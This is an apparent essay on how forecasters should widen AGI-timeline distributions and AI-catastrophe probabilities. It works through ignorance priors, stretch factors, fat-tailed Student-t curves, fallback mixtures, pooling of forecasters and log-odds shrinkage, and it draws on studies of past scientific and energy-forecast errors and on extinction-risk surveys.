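The example is rather unfair to the real Moravec. Commenters pointed out that in his book he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach humanlike computing power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. One of them quoted a passage in which he puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. So although the character's forecast fails in the dialogue, we can't yet count Moravec's real forecast as a miss.

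Some missing hypotheses deserve more probability than others. Humbali suggests that AGI might require simulating every neurotransmitter molecule in a brain, and Yudkowsky dismisses this because it would mean that evolution had found an almost perfectly efficient design. He finds it more plausible that slow changes inside neurons do more computing than Moravec assumed. Humbali finds the two possibilities equally plausible. Yudkowsky says he judges between them from his experience of where forecasts go wrong, which is hard for anyone else to check.

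His experience didn't always serve him well. In the same dialogue, he suspects that enlarging the design behind GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would stop helping not far beyond GPT-3's level. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later post on the blog that reviewed the Open Philanthropy report, concludes that the report was right about the benefits of scale and that most challenges to its assumptions have failed. Forecasters who widen their forecasts only for surprises that feel realistic may therefore fail to allow for the surprise that actually happens.

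Knowing the likely direction of a surprise also changes the median. Yudkowsky expects researchers to find more efficient methods, which would bring AGI earlier than a calculation based on today's methods implies. Lifland moved his own forecast later, partly because data might run short. Both named something a model might be missing, and their corrections do more than widen the distribution.

The Open Philanthropy character asks how Yudkowsky can know that the biological estimate is too late if it contains almost no information about when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky partly concedes. He revises his claim to say that the method provides very little information, and that he thinks its dates are too late because of his separate view of AI progress. Someone who doesn't share that view has no reason to adopt an earlier median.

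### Losing confidence in favour of what?

Another commenter under the dialogue argues that a forecaster who loses faith in a model of when AGI will arrive should return to their prior, meaning the forecast they would have held without the model. That prior could be any forecast, so if everyone had started out expecting AGI within 5 years, a forecaster who began to doubt an argument for later dates would move earlier. The same commenter and another named Adele Lopez both say that a good forecast already includes the forecaster's uncertainty, so merely being reminded of it should not change the forecast.

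The prior would settle the matter if there were only one. A popular candidate uses nothing except the age of a process. It assumes that we are looking at the process at a random point in its total life. Half the time we will be in the first half, with more of the process still to come than has already passed. If the process has lasted *T* years, then:

chance that it lasts at least *m* more years = *T* / (*T* + *m*)

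Setting this to one half gives a median remaining life of *T* years. The process has a 25% chance of ending within *T*/3 years and a 25% chance of lasting more than another 3*T* years.

To apply the rule to AGI, we have to decide when the search for it began. We could choose 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College gave the field of AI its name, or 2012, when the current boom in neural networks began with a wide win in an image-recognition contest. Yudkowsky's example starts with the origin of our species. We could also measure progress by total research effort instead of years. If effort has long grown by 20% a year and keeps doing so, the total doubles in less than 4 years.

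| What we count | Amount so far | Middle half of the forecast, in years | Median, in years | Chance of AGI within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since our species began | 50,000 | 17,000 to 150,000 | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| Years since 1956 | 70 | 23 to 210 | 70 | 13% |
| Years since 2012 | 14 | 5 to 42 | 14 | 42% |
| Research effort growing 20% a year | Any amount | 1.6 to 7.6 | 3.8 | 84% |

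Every row uses the same rule and the same assumption of ignorance, but the medians range from less than 4 years to 50,000 years. Suppose a forecaster's model gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving within 10 years, and they give a prior 30% of the weight in their forecast. Counting from 2012 puts the combined chance at about 41%. Counting from 1956 lowers it to 32%, and counting from the start of our species lowers it to 28%. The prior gets the same weight in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the choice of starting point.

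Tom Davidson made a more careful attempt in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, using what he calls semi-informative priors. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He treats each year of AI research as a trial with an unknown chance of producing AGI, and lowers his estimate of that chance after each failure. If the estimate for the first year is 1 in *N*, then after *T* failed years it is 1 in (*N* + *T*).

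With *N* set to 2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula that gives almost the same forecast as counting years from 1956. Davidson thinks 1 in 2 is absurdly high for the first year of a difficult research project. He bases his central value of about 1 in 300 on how often other ambitious goals in science and technology have succeeded. After 70 years without AGI, that value gives a 2.6% chance in the next 10 years and a median 369 years away.

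Davidson also treats each increase in AI research and computing power as a trial, because both have grown quickly. This gives higher chances than treating each year as a trial. His central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, but other choices he found plausible gave between 1% and 18%, so even a careful method that starts from ignorance leaves a wide range. The method is better than picking a start date because a critic can dispute each input separately. But it deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems already are, so a forecaster who knows something about them has good reason to reach a different estimate.

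As a last resort, Humbali argues that Yudkowsky should move at least part of the way towards the forecasts of credible people, but the people he counts as credible are the ones he spends time with. Yudkowsky asks why he shouldn't poll everyone on Earth instead. He also says that he doesn't regard Humbali as an equal, which isn't a general answer to disagreement. Ord makes a much stronger argument, because he considers well-informed people who disagree in both directions and doesn't treat one group as the neutral point.

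Even a respected group's forecast can be a poor one to move towards. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that a timeline centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", and places most current discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. A forecaster who expected AGI in 2035 but moved towards 2052 in 2021, purely out of modesty, would have moved away from the dates that informed opinion later favoured. Informed opinion may also be wrong, and AGI could still arrive in the 2050s.

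### Where repeated stretching leads

If a forecaster stretches their own forecast to avoid choosing a prior, the stretching still moves it toward a particular distribution, which depends on the scale used.

Stretching a forecast on the log scale keeps the median fixed but moves the earlier half of the probability towards the present and the later half towards the infinite future. In the limit, the forecaster believes that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving immediately and a 50% chance of never arriving. If A stretches by a factor of 10, they give a 24% chance to AGI within a month and a 15% chance to it taking more than 1,000 years, which nobody who began with a range of 2 to 8 years believes.

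Stretching a forecast on the calendar scale pushes probability into the past. For example, a normal curve with an 80% range of 1 to 7 years has about 4% of its probability before today. Cutting off that part, because AGI hasn't arrived, puts the median at 4.1 years. If the curve is first stretched by a factor of 3, 28% of its probability is in the past. Removing that part and scaling up the rest puts the median at 6.6 years. Larger factors move the median later still, towards a forecast that AGI will never arrive.

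| Stretch factor | Log scale: A's 80% interval | Log scale: A's median | Calendar scale: median after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 8 years | 4 years | 4.1 years |
| 2 | 1 to 16 years | 4 years | 5.2 years |
| 3 | 6 months to 32 years | 4 years | 6.6 years |
| 10 | 1.4 days to 4,096 years | 4 years | 17.4 years |

So Humbali would be right that the median moves later when a forecaster stretches their distribution in calendar years and discards the dates already past. But it moves because the forecaster can discard impossible dates only on the early side, and the doubt that led them to widen was no reason to expect a delay.

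Small stretches cause the same trouble if people repeat them. A forecaster who widens only because they might be wrong has no reason to stop, because the widened forecast might be wrong too. Doubling the width of A's range of 2 to 8 years three times on the log scale turns it into about 6 days to 1,024 years.

### The case for a measured correction

People who want to widen forecasts by a measured amount have a reason to stop before reaching maximum entropy. They multiply the spread by a factor, such as 1.5 or 2, calculated from how often the ranges contain the truth. Once 80% ranges contain it 80% of the time, the factor is 1 and no more widening is needed.

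A record of giving ranges that were too narrow is also a specific reason to widen. Yudkowsky tells Humbali that he moves his own AGI dates a little later because events have tended to take longer than he expected. He can do this without knowing what will cause the next delay. If past errors can justify moving a median, they can also justify changing the width of a range, provided they come from similar forecasts. The comment about the three kinds of error similarly argues that people who know which way they usually err in calculations should correct for it.

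Few AGI forecasters have such a record. The psychologists' factors come from other people answering other questions, and a forecaster may have corrected for overprecision before publishing. So when critics ask for a reason to widen, they are asking for evidence that this forecaster's ranges on this kind of question are still too narrow.

People who think a forecast is too confident can also dispute the reasoning behind it. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi sets out to argue that AGI isn't extremely likely to arrive within 10 years, and he has elsewhere challenged particular intuitions behind the shorter forecasts. If he is right about those intuitions, the forecasts should move later. A general appeal to modesty gives no reason to move them later rather than earlier.

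Even a modest stretch has implications that someone could check in the same way. Multiplying A's spread by 1.5 on the log scale gives an 80% interval of about 1.4 to 11 years. This lowers the chance of AGI within 5 years only from 66% to 61%, but it raises the chance within one year from 0.5% to 4.4%. The experiments give A some reason to suspect that 0.5% is too low, but they don't show what AI companies could build by next year. If A knows enough about current systems to rule out most of the routes to AGI within a year, A should remove the probability that the stretch added to that year, but may keep what it added to later dates.

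## The case for changing the shape instead: fat tails and mixtures

Suppose A stretches a forecast, then removes the probability this added to next year but keeps what it added to later decades. A has now changed the forecast's shape as well as its width. Much of the research on past scientific errors points towards this kind of correction. It suggests that people often judge ordinary errors fairly well but allow too little for rare errors that are many times larger. If so, the middle of a forecast should stay roughly where it is, and the tails, the parts far from the middle, should get more probability.

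### When the spread itself is uncertain

A forecaster who uses a normal curve assumes that they know how large their errors usually are. Suppose instead that they are 90% sure the standard deviation of their errors is 1, but think there is a 10% chance that it is 4. They should then expect errors larger than 4 in 3.2% of cases, compared with 0.006% if they were certain that the standard deviation was 1. Almost all of that 3.2% comes from the 10% chance that the standard deviation is 4.

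The physicist Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, writes the general case as an average of normal curves, where *f*(*t*) is the probability that the standard deviation is *t*:

*P*(*x*) = ∫ *f*(*t*) × exp(−*x*² / 2*t*²) / (*t*√(2π)) d*t*

If *f* is a spike at one value, the result is a normal curve. If *f* covers a wide range of values, the small ones produce a tall centre and the large ones produce long tails.

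One choice of *f* gives the Student-t distribution, which statisticians also use when they have only a few observations from which to estimate a standard deviation. The derivation is easier with the precision, *w* = 1/*t*², which is high when the spread is small. Let *w* follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, with mean 1/*s*² and shape *ν*/2. Leaving out constants, the normal curve contributes *w*^(1/2) × exp(−*wx*²/2), and the gamma distribution contributes *w*^(*ν*/2 − 1) × exp(−*wνs*²/2). Their product is:

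*w*^((*ν* + 1)/2 − 1) × exp(−*w*(*νs*² + *x*²)/2)

This is another gamma curve in *w*, and the area under it is proportional to (*νs*² + *x*²)^(−(*ν* + 1)/2). Dividing by a constant gives the Student-t curve:

*P*(*x*) ∝ (1 + *x*²/(*νs*²))^(−(*ν* + 1)/2)

Here *s* sets the width of the middle, and the degrees of freedom, *ν*, measure how well the forecaster knows the spread. When *ν* is very large, the curve is practically normal. When *ν* is 1, it is a Cauchy curve, whose tails are so heavy that it has no average. Far from the centre, doubling the distance divides the chance of an error beyond it by about 2^*ν*, or 8 when *ν* is 3. On a normal curve, going from 3 to 6 standard deviations divides that chance by more than a million.

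The size of a correction therefore depends on the shape. Suppose a forecaster has a reliable 50% range and wants to turn it into a wider one. The range needs the following multipliers:

| Shape of the errors | 50% to 80% range | 50% to 90% range | 50% to 98% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| Cauchy | 3.1 | 6.3 | 32 |

Gelman's rule, which triples the width of a 50% interval to get a 95% interval, is about right for a normal curve. For a t curve with 3 degrees of freedom, the multiplier would be 4.2.

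Suppose A keeps the same 50% range, about 2.8 to 5.8 years, but replaces the normal curve with a t curve with 3 degrees of freedom, still on the log scale. The 80% interval widens only slightly, from 2–8 years to about 1.8–8.7. The chance that AGI takes more than 20 years rises from 0.15% to 2.2%. But the t curve is symmetrical, so the chance of AGI within a year also rises, from 0.5% to 3.1%.

### What past errors look like

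We can't tell from a single miss rate whether a forecast's tails are too thin or the whole forecast is too narrow. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found that physicists had consistently understated their errors when measuring the fundamental constants. They used a surprise index, the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the earlier value. The index should be 2% if errors follow the reported normal curve, but it ranged from about 10% to 40%, according to Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*. Either fat tails or normal curves that were too narrow by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8 would explain those figures.

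To tell the two explanations apart, we need to count how many errors exceed each of several sizes. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, did this with 340 old measurements from nuclear and particle physics. For the true value of each, he used a recent measurement at least four times as precise. The 1961 value for the mass of the electron, for example, was wrong by 3.3 times its stated standard error. Between 15% and 30% of the old values were wrong by more than 2 standard errors, whereas a normal curve predicts 5%. About 5% were wrong by more than 4 standard errors, roughly 700 times as many as a normal curve predicts.

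Shlyakhter also tried a normal curve with an adjustable width, which is what a stretch factor produces, but ruled it out because it fitted the combined data so badly. He had already discarded every error larger than 10 standard errors to exclude major mistakes, so the real tails were probably even heavier than his data showed.

Bailey had far more data, about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided each difference by the pair's combined uncertainty. Some of the measurements came from laboratories that measured the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing one another's answers.

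| Disagreement, in combined standard uncertainties | Normal curve | Medicine | Particle physics | Nuclear physics | Between laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 32% | 47% | 41% | 38% | 58% |
| More than 2 | 4.6% | 18% | 16% | 16% | 35% |
| More than 3 | 0.27% | 7.4% | 7.5% | 8.2% | 23% |
| More than 5 | 0.00006% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 12% |

No single stretch factor fits the particle physics figures. Widening the normal curve by a factor of 1.2 gives the right share of disagreements larger than 1, but implies that about 1 pair in 26,000 will disagree by more than 5, when the actual figure is 1 in 42. Widening it by a factor of 2.2 gives the right share beyond 5, but puts 65% of pairs beyond 1 instead of 41%. Student-t curves with about 2 or 3 degrees of freedom fit most of the data well. Bailey concludes that researchers judge the scale of their uncertainties fairly accurately,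 as we would expect if the main problem is in the tails.

He suggests that the tails come from the way scientists check their work. They repeat a measurement under different conditions and look for the cause if the results disagree. This usually exposes a large error, but it can miss one that the repetitions share. In his model, the number of degrees of freedom depends on how many truly independent checks the researchers make, and they usually make few. In 1996, Germany's national metrology institute reported a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one, and its scientists took eight years to find the faulty assumption. A forecaster's model of AI progress has had few independent checks, so this explanation gives some reason to expect fat tails in its errors too.

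Forecasts of human affairs resemble AGI timelines more than measurements do, but they fit the theory less well. *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) examined forecasts for more than 170 parts of the US energy sector. A normal curve underestimated the extreme outcomes, and triangular distributions did worse because they assign zero probability to anything outside their limits.

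The forecasts came from the *Annual Energy Outlook*, which in 1983, 1985 and 1987 gave low, reference and high figures for 1990. It attached no probability to the ranges. Shlyakhter treated them as 68% ranges in a second 1994 work, *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*. He set aside about a quarter of the forecasts because they were wrong by more than 100 times the half-width of the range. The remaining errors still had heavy tails, but the ranges were also far too narrow in the middle of the distribution. On the curve he fitted to these errors, only about 28% of outcomes fall between the low and high figures. On a normal curve, a 28% range has to be made nearly 3 times as wide to cover 68%. The 1987 forecasts were somewhat more accurate than the 1983 ones, but their ranges were also narrower, so large misses relative to the range were about as common. United Nations forecasts of national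 populations showed a similar pattern of errors.

The theory that people get the middle right and only the tails wrong fits laboratories, which can repeat a measurement and look for errors, but it doesn't fit the energy forecasters or Alpert and Raiffa's students. The students' 50% ranges contained the truth only a third of the time. An AGI forecaster has more in common with the energy forecasters, and may need to widen the middle of the forecast modestly as well as lengthen the tail.

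### A fallback in case the model is wrong

A t curve enlarges both tails, whether or not the forecaster has a reason to doubt both. A mixture, meaning a weighted average of several distributions, can enlarge mainly the late one. Suppose A puts 80% of the weight on their own curve and 20% on the possibility that the model behind it is simply wrong. A then needs a fallback, a forecast to use in that case. Let it be a lognormal curve with a median of 30 years and a log standard deviation of 1.5, which gives it an 80% interval of about 4 to 205 years. For any date:

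chance of AGI by then = 0.8 × chance on A's curve + 0.2 × chance on the fallback

The chance of AGI within 5 years is 66% on A's curve and 12% on the fallback, so the mixture gives 0.8 × 66% + 0.2 × 12%, or 55%.

| | A's original forecast | Stretched by 2, log scale | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI within 1 year | 0.5% | 10% | 0.65% |
| Chance within 5 years | 66% | 58% | 55% |
| Chance of more than 20 years | 0.15% | 7% | 12% |
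| Median | 4 years | 4 years | 4.6 years |
| 80% interval | 2 to 8 years | 1 to 16 years | 2.1 to 30 years |

The mixture gives more probability to distant dates than the stretch does, and it leaves the chance of AGI next year almost unchanged. A can accept that AGI might take 30 years without raising the chance that it arrives within a year to 10%.

The mixture also moves the median later, so it isn't a pure widening. The median moves because A thinks that if the model fails, AGI will probably take longer than the model implies. A forecaster who, like Yudkowsky, expects AGI to come sooner if the model fails can choose a fallback with earlier dates. Lifland's adjustment for unknown flaws in his group's computer model had a similar effect to A's mixture.

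Writing down a fallback partly answers critics who ask what a forecaster should believe after losing confidence in a model. The fallback covers hypotheses that A hasn't thought of, and anyone who disagrees with it can object to its dates or its weight. For a single yes-or-no risk, the same reasoning keeps the probability estimate from falling below a minimum.

### Pooling forecasters

Instead of inventing a fallback, A could use another forecaster's curve. Averaging the probabilities that several people give to each date produces a mixture too, and its width has two sources. On the log scale, if every curve is lognormal:

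total variance = average variance within the forecasts + variance between their medians

A's and B's curves each have a standard deviation of 0.54, so each has a variance of 0.54², or 0.29. Their median waiting times, 4 and 16 years, are 1.39 apart on the log scale. Each is therefore 0.69 from the midpoint, and the variance between them is 0.69², or 0.48. The total variance is 0.77, which gives a standard deviation of 0.88 instead of 0.54.

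The pooled forecast has a median of 8 years and an 80% interval of about 2.5 to 25 years. More than 60% of its variance comes from the disagreement between A and B. Pooling doesn't require anyone to choose a stretch factor, and the pooled forecast narrows if the two forecasters come to agree.

Averaging the ends of the intervals gives a different result. On the log scale, the average of 2–8 and 8–32 years is 4–16 years. This interval is no wider on that scale than A's or B's, because the calculation ignores how far apart their forecasts are.

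*Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* (Park and Budescu, 2015) describes an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage firm gave 90% ranges for five quantities up to three months ahead. Gaba and colleagues then combined the answers in groups of up to 20 people. When they averaged the ends of the ranges, the combined ranges were still too narrow. When they used the lowest and highest ends in each group, the ranges were too wide, containing the truth nearly 100% of the time in groups of 20. Averaging the probabilities fell between the two and reduced overconfidence significantly.

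Park and Budescu then tested several methods on data from two other studies, and all of them improved calibration somewhat. The best balance of accuracy and informativeness came from combining the lower quartile of the low ends with the upper quartile of the high ends, which ignores the most extreme answers. But their formula for averaging probabilities leaves out the variance between the midpoints. Applied to A and B on the log scale, it would give 4 to 16 years again, without the extra width that comes from disagreement.

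Pooling can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. If A and B had the same median, the variance between them would be zero, and the pool would be as narrow as their own forecasts, however overconfident both were. The analysts' forecasts were much easier to combine than AGI timelines because everyone was predicting the same well-defined quantity. Pooling AGI forecasts that use different definitions would add the differences between the definitions to the uncertainty about the date.

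In his essay for Forethought, Ord suggests that a reasonable approach would be to mix three forecasts from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra (who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2020 report). All three predict when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians are very different, but the curves have similar shapes and overlap a good deal. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier.

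Long right tails are already common in published timelines, and Kokotajlo's and Ord's are longer than those of a lognormal curve. A lognormal with the same 10th percentile and median would put Kokotajlo's 90th percentile at 16 years instead of roughly 25, and Ord's at 48 instead of 100. Adding a fallback to either forecast might count the same doubts twice.

A fallback makes more sense for a forecast that leaves almost no tail, such as Amodei's from early 2025, if we again read it as a 95% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. Giving A's fallback 20% of the weight lowers that chance to about 79%. This is close to the 75% from a stretch of 2.4, but here the correction comes from an explicit 20% chance that the whole argument is wrong.

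### What the tail rests on

A's 20% weight and the fallback's 30-year median are judgements that don't come from the historical studies. Changing the weight to 10% makes the chance that AGI takes more than 20 years 6%, and changing it to 30% makes it 18%. With the weight at 20%, moving the fallback's median from 15 to 60 years raises the chance from 9% to 15%. Choosing a fallback also brings back the problem of choosing a prior.

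But the weight limits how much a poor fallback can distort the forecast. With 20% on the fallback, no choice of fallback can change the probability of AGI by any date by more than 20 percentage points, whereas a stretch factor has no such limit. Forecasters can also use past errors to set the weight roughly, starting from how often similar models have failed badly, though the record for models of AI progress is short.

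Tails are also very hard to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field lacks the resolved forecasts it would need to measure calibration. Even with those forecasts, the test would be slow. Suppose a forecaster uses normal curves with accurate 50% ranges, but the errors follow a t curve with 3 degrees of freedom. The forecaster's 90% ranges would miss 16% of the time instead of 10%, and telling those rates apart with any confidence takes more than a hundred resolved forecasts.

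But A can learn something about the late tail by waiting. A's own curve gave a 10% chance of 8 years passing without AGI, and the fallback gave an 81% chance. If that happens, the weight on the fallback should rise from 20% to 67% by Bayes' rule. After 12 years without AGI, it should be about 90%. A gets no similar warning about the early tail, because AGI would already have arrived by the time A learned that the tail was too thin.

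Finally, a fat tail can dominate any calculation that uses an average. Several of Bailey's fitted curves have fewer than 2 degrees of freedom, so they have no finite standard deviation. The problem is worse on the log scale. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a Student-t curve, the average waiting time is infinite, however many degrees of freedom the curve has.

The average wait in A's mixture is finite, but it is still sensitive to the shape of the fallback. The average is 4.6 years on A's own curve and 22 years in the mixture, and the fallback accounts for more than four fifths of those 22 years despite having only a fifth of the weight. Hardly any evidence could settle whether the fallback's log standard deviation should be 1.5 or 2, yet raising it from 1.5 to 2 increases the average wait to 48 years. The same change moves the chance of AGI within 5 years only from 55% to 57%,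 and the chance that it takes more than 20 years stays at about 12%.

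## Widening a single risk probability

Someone who wants to widen a 10% chance of AI catastrophe can shrink it towards another number or replace it with a range such as 5 to 15%. Only shrinking it necessarily changes how much they should be willing to pay to prevent the catastrophe.

### Log odds and the anchor

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

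*L*(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, while 10% and 90% have log odds of −2.2 and +2.2. Evidence that doubles the odds moves a forecast the same distance on this scale whether it starts at 1% or 50%. The scale also has no ends, so no correction can push a probability below 0% or above 100%.

To shrink a probability *p* towards an anchor *a*, take a weighted average of their log odds:

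new *L* = *c* × *L*(*p*) + (1 − *c*) × *L*(*a*)

Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives this rule for a decision maker who consults one forecaster, with an extra term for forecasters who always lean in one direction. If *c* is 1, the decision maker should adopt the forecast unchanged. An overconfident forecaster has a *c* below 1. If the forecaster is underconfident, *c* is above 1 and the rule moves the forecast away from the anchor.

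When *c* is one half and the anchor is 50%, the rule takes the square root of the odds, so 1% becomes 9%, 10% becomes 25% and 90% becomes 75%. A stretch factor of 2 has a similar effect on a timeline. It raised B's chance of AGI within 5 years from 1.6% to 14%, and this rule would raise it to 11%.

If the anchor is 1% instead, the same halfway move takes 10% down to 3.2%. The forecaster discounts their own judgement equally in both cases, and whether the stated risk rises or falls depends only on the anchor. In Kahn's model, the anchor is the event's probability given background information alone, so it is 50% only for events that initially looked as likely as not.

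| Stated probability | Halfway to 50% | Halfway to 5% | Halfway to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9% | 2.3% | 1% |
| 10% | 25% | 7% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 75% | 41% | 23% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 88% | 76% |

People hold views as far apart as the top and bottom rows. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from under 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), although the people listed don't all mean the same thing by catastrophe.

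### How the outcomes are divided

The usual argument for an anchor of 50% is that someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question should consider both answers equally likely. But the same person could divide the possibilities differently. If the outcomes are extinction, a lesser catastrophe and neither, equal treatment gives extinction a probability of 33%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey in which 241 language models had to choose the most likely main cause of an AI disaster from a list of four. Treating those four causes and "no disaster" as equally likely gives disaster a probability of 80%. Shrinking 10% halfway in log-odds towards anchors of 33%, 50% and 80% gives 19%, 25% and 40%. Ignorance priors over dates also depend on how the possibilities are divided.

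In 2005, the psychologist Craig Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen found that people's stated probabilities lean towards an equal split across whatever outcomes the question lists, a bias they called partition dependence. Answers to a yes-or-no question about a rare event may therefore already be too close to 50%, in which case shrinking them towards 50% would increase the error.

Shrinking a whole risk also gives a different result from shrinking its parts. Suppose a 10% risk of disaster consists of four causes, each with a 2.5% chance of bringing it about. Halving the log odds of each cause raises its probability to 13.8%, for a total of 55%, while shrinking the 10% directly gives 25%. Dividing the risk by decade widens the gap further. A constant risk that reaches 10% over a century is about 1% per decade, and shrinking each decade's risk separately gives 62% for the century.

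### The 2022 tournament and later estimates

The best-known estimates of extinction risk from AI come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together experts on the risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%.

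Moving both medians halfway to 50% in log odds would raise the superforecasters' to about 6% and the experts' to about 15%. The ratio between them would fall from about 8 to less than 3, but the gap would grow from under 3 percentage points to about 9. Moving them halfway to 1% instead would raise the superforecasters' median to 0.6% and lower the experts' to 1.7%.

The individual answers varied far more than the medians. A commenter under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* calculated that the 5th percentile of the tournament's answers on AI extinction was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. Moving each estimate halfway towards 50% on the log-odds scale would multiply the low one by about a thousand, to 0.1%, but raise the high one only to 43%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially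 changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

Later surveys mostly ask about different outcomes, so their numbers don't show whether anyone changed their mind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and set no deadline. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, three of its four versions of the question had a median of 5% and the other had 10%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave separate estimates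 for scenarios with slow and rapid AI progress until 2030.

| Group | Outcome | Median | Halfway to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 6% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | 15% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% | 19% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 12.5% |
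| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | 25% |
| Attendees of a 2026 summit on existential security | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 37% |

Shrinking towards 50% raises every figure because every median is below 50%. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median answer of 40 to 60% before it began, which shrinkage would barely change. It would be odd if only the people who thought extinction unlikely needed correcting for overconfidence.

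Some evidence also suggests that the format of these questions inflates the answers. In a public survey run alongside the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% among people who answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million among people who answered in odds. The two versions also came with different examples, which may explain part of the gap. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected the effect to be smaller for experts, because most had settled views, and for superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. Nobody seems to have tested this on either group. If the format raised the experts' answers even slightly, their 3% is higher than what they believe, and moving it to 15% would take it further from their view.

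### When the argument itself is wrong

There is a much better reason to raise a very small probability than general humility. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation of a risk only gives the risk if the calculation is sound. With *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

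This is the two-part mixture from the previous section, applied to one event instead of a range of dates. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Together these contribute one in a million, so the reader's probability should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the argument would be far more likely to have been flawed than sound.

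One in a thousand is probably too generous to the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and a paper can be wrong without anyone retracting it. They suggest estimating the chance of a flaw in three parts:

*P*(*A*) = *P*(theory is adequate) × *P*(model is adequate, given the theory) × *P*(calculations are correct)

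If the three parts of an argument are 95%, 90% and 99% likely to be correct, the argument has a 15% chance of containing a flaw. Arguments about whether AI is safe involve little arithmetic, so most of the doubt is about the theory and the model.

Suppose someone has an argument that AI has only a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. They think there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case they would fall back on the AI researchers' median of 5%. Their probability should then be 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.5%, fifty times the original estimate. If the argument had given 10%, the same correction would lower it only to 9.5%. Halving the log odds would instead raise it to 25%, so the formula gives much less support to changing moderate estimates.

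An obvious objection is that a flawed argument could have overstated the risk as easily as understated it. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but when the stated risk is extremely low, practically any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument can only raise the estimate. How far it rises still depends on the risk someone would assume if the argument failed. Someone who would then put it at 0.1% should move from 0.01% to only about 0.02%.

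The formula is also meant for probabilities that come from a particular argument. A superforecaster who gives 0.38% after weighing several arguments may have already allowed for the chance that each is wrong, so a reader who applies the formula to that figure could count the same doubt twice.

### Probabilities near 1

Ord and colleagues say that doubt about the argument should also reduce extremely high estimates. With the same 10% chance of a flaw and the same fallback of 5%, a 99.9% chance of catastrophe falls to about 90%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe therefore rises from 0.1% to almost 10%, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to plan for the years afterwards.

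Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, makes a version of this argument against people who give catastrophe a probability of 80% or more. He distinguishes the probability a model produces from the probability someone should hold after allowing for the model being wrong, and he suspects that the most worried people don't make that allowance. His own estimate of doom by 2070 is around 10%. He expects flaws partly because he thinks many early arguments about AI risk assumed designs that look little like today's systems. He also thinks that people who find the whole subject implausible don't spend years writing counterarguments, which may make the surviving arguments look stronger than they are.

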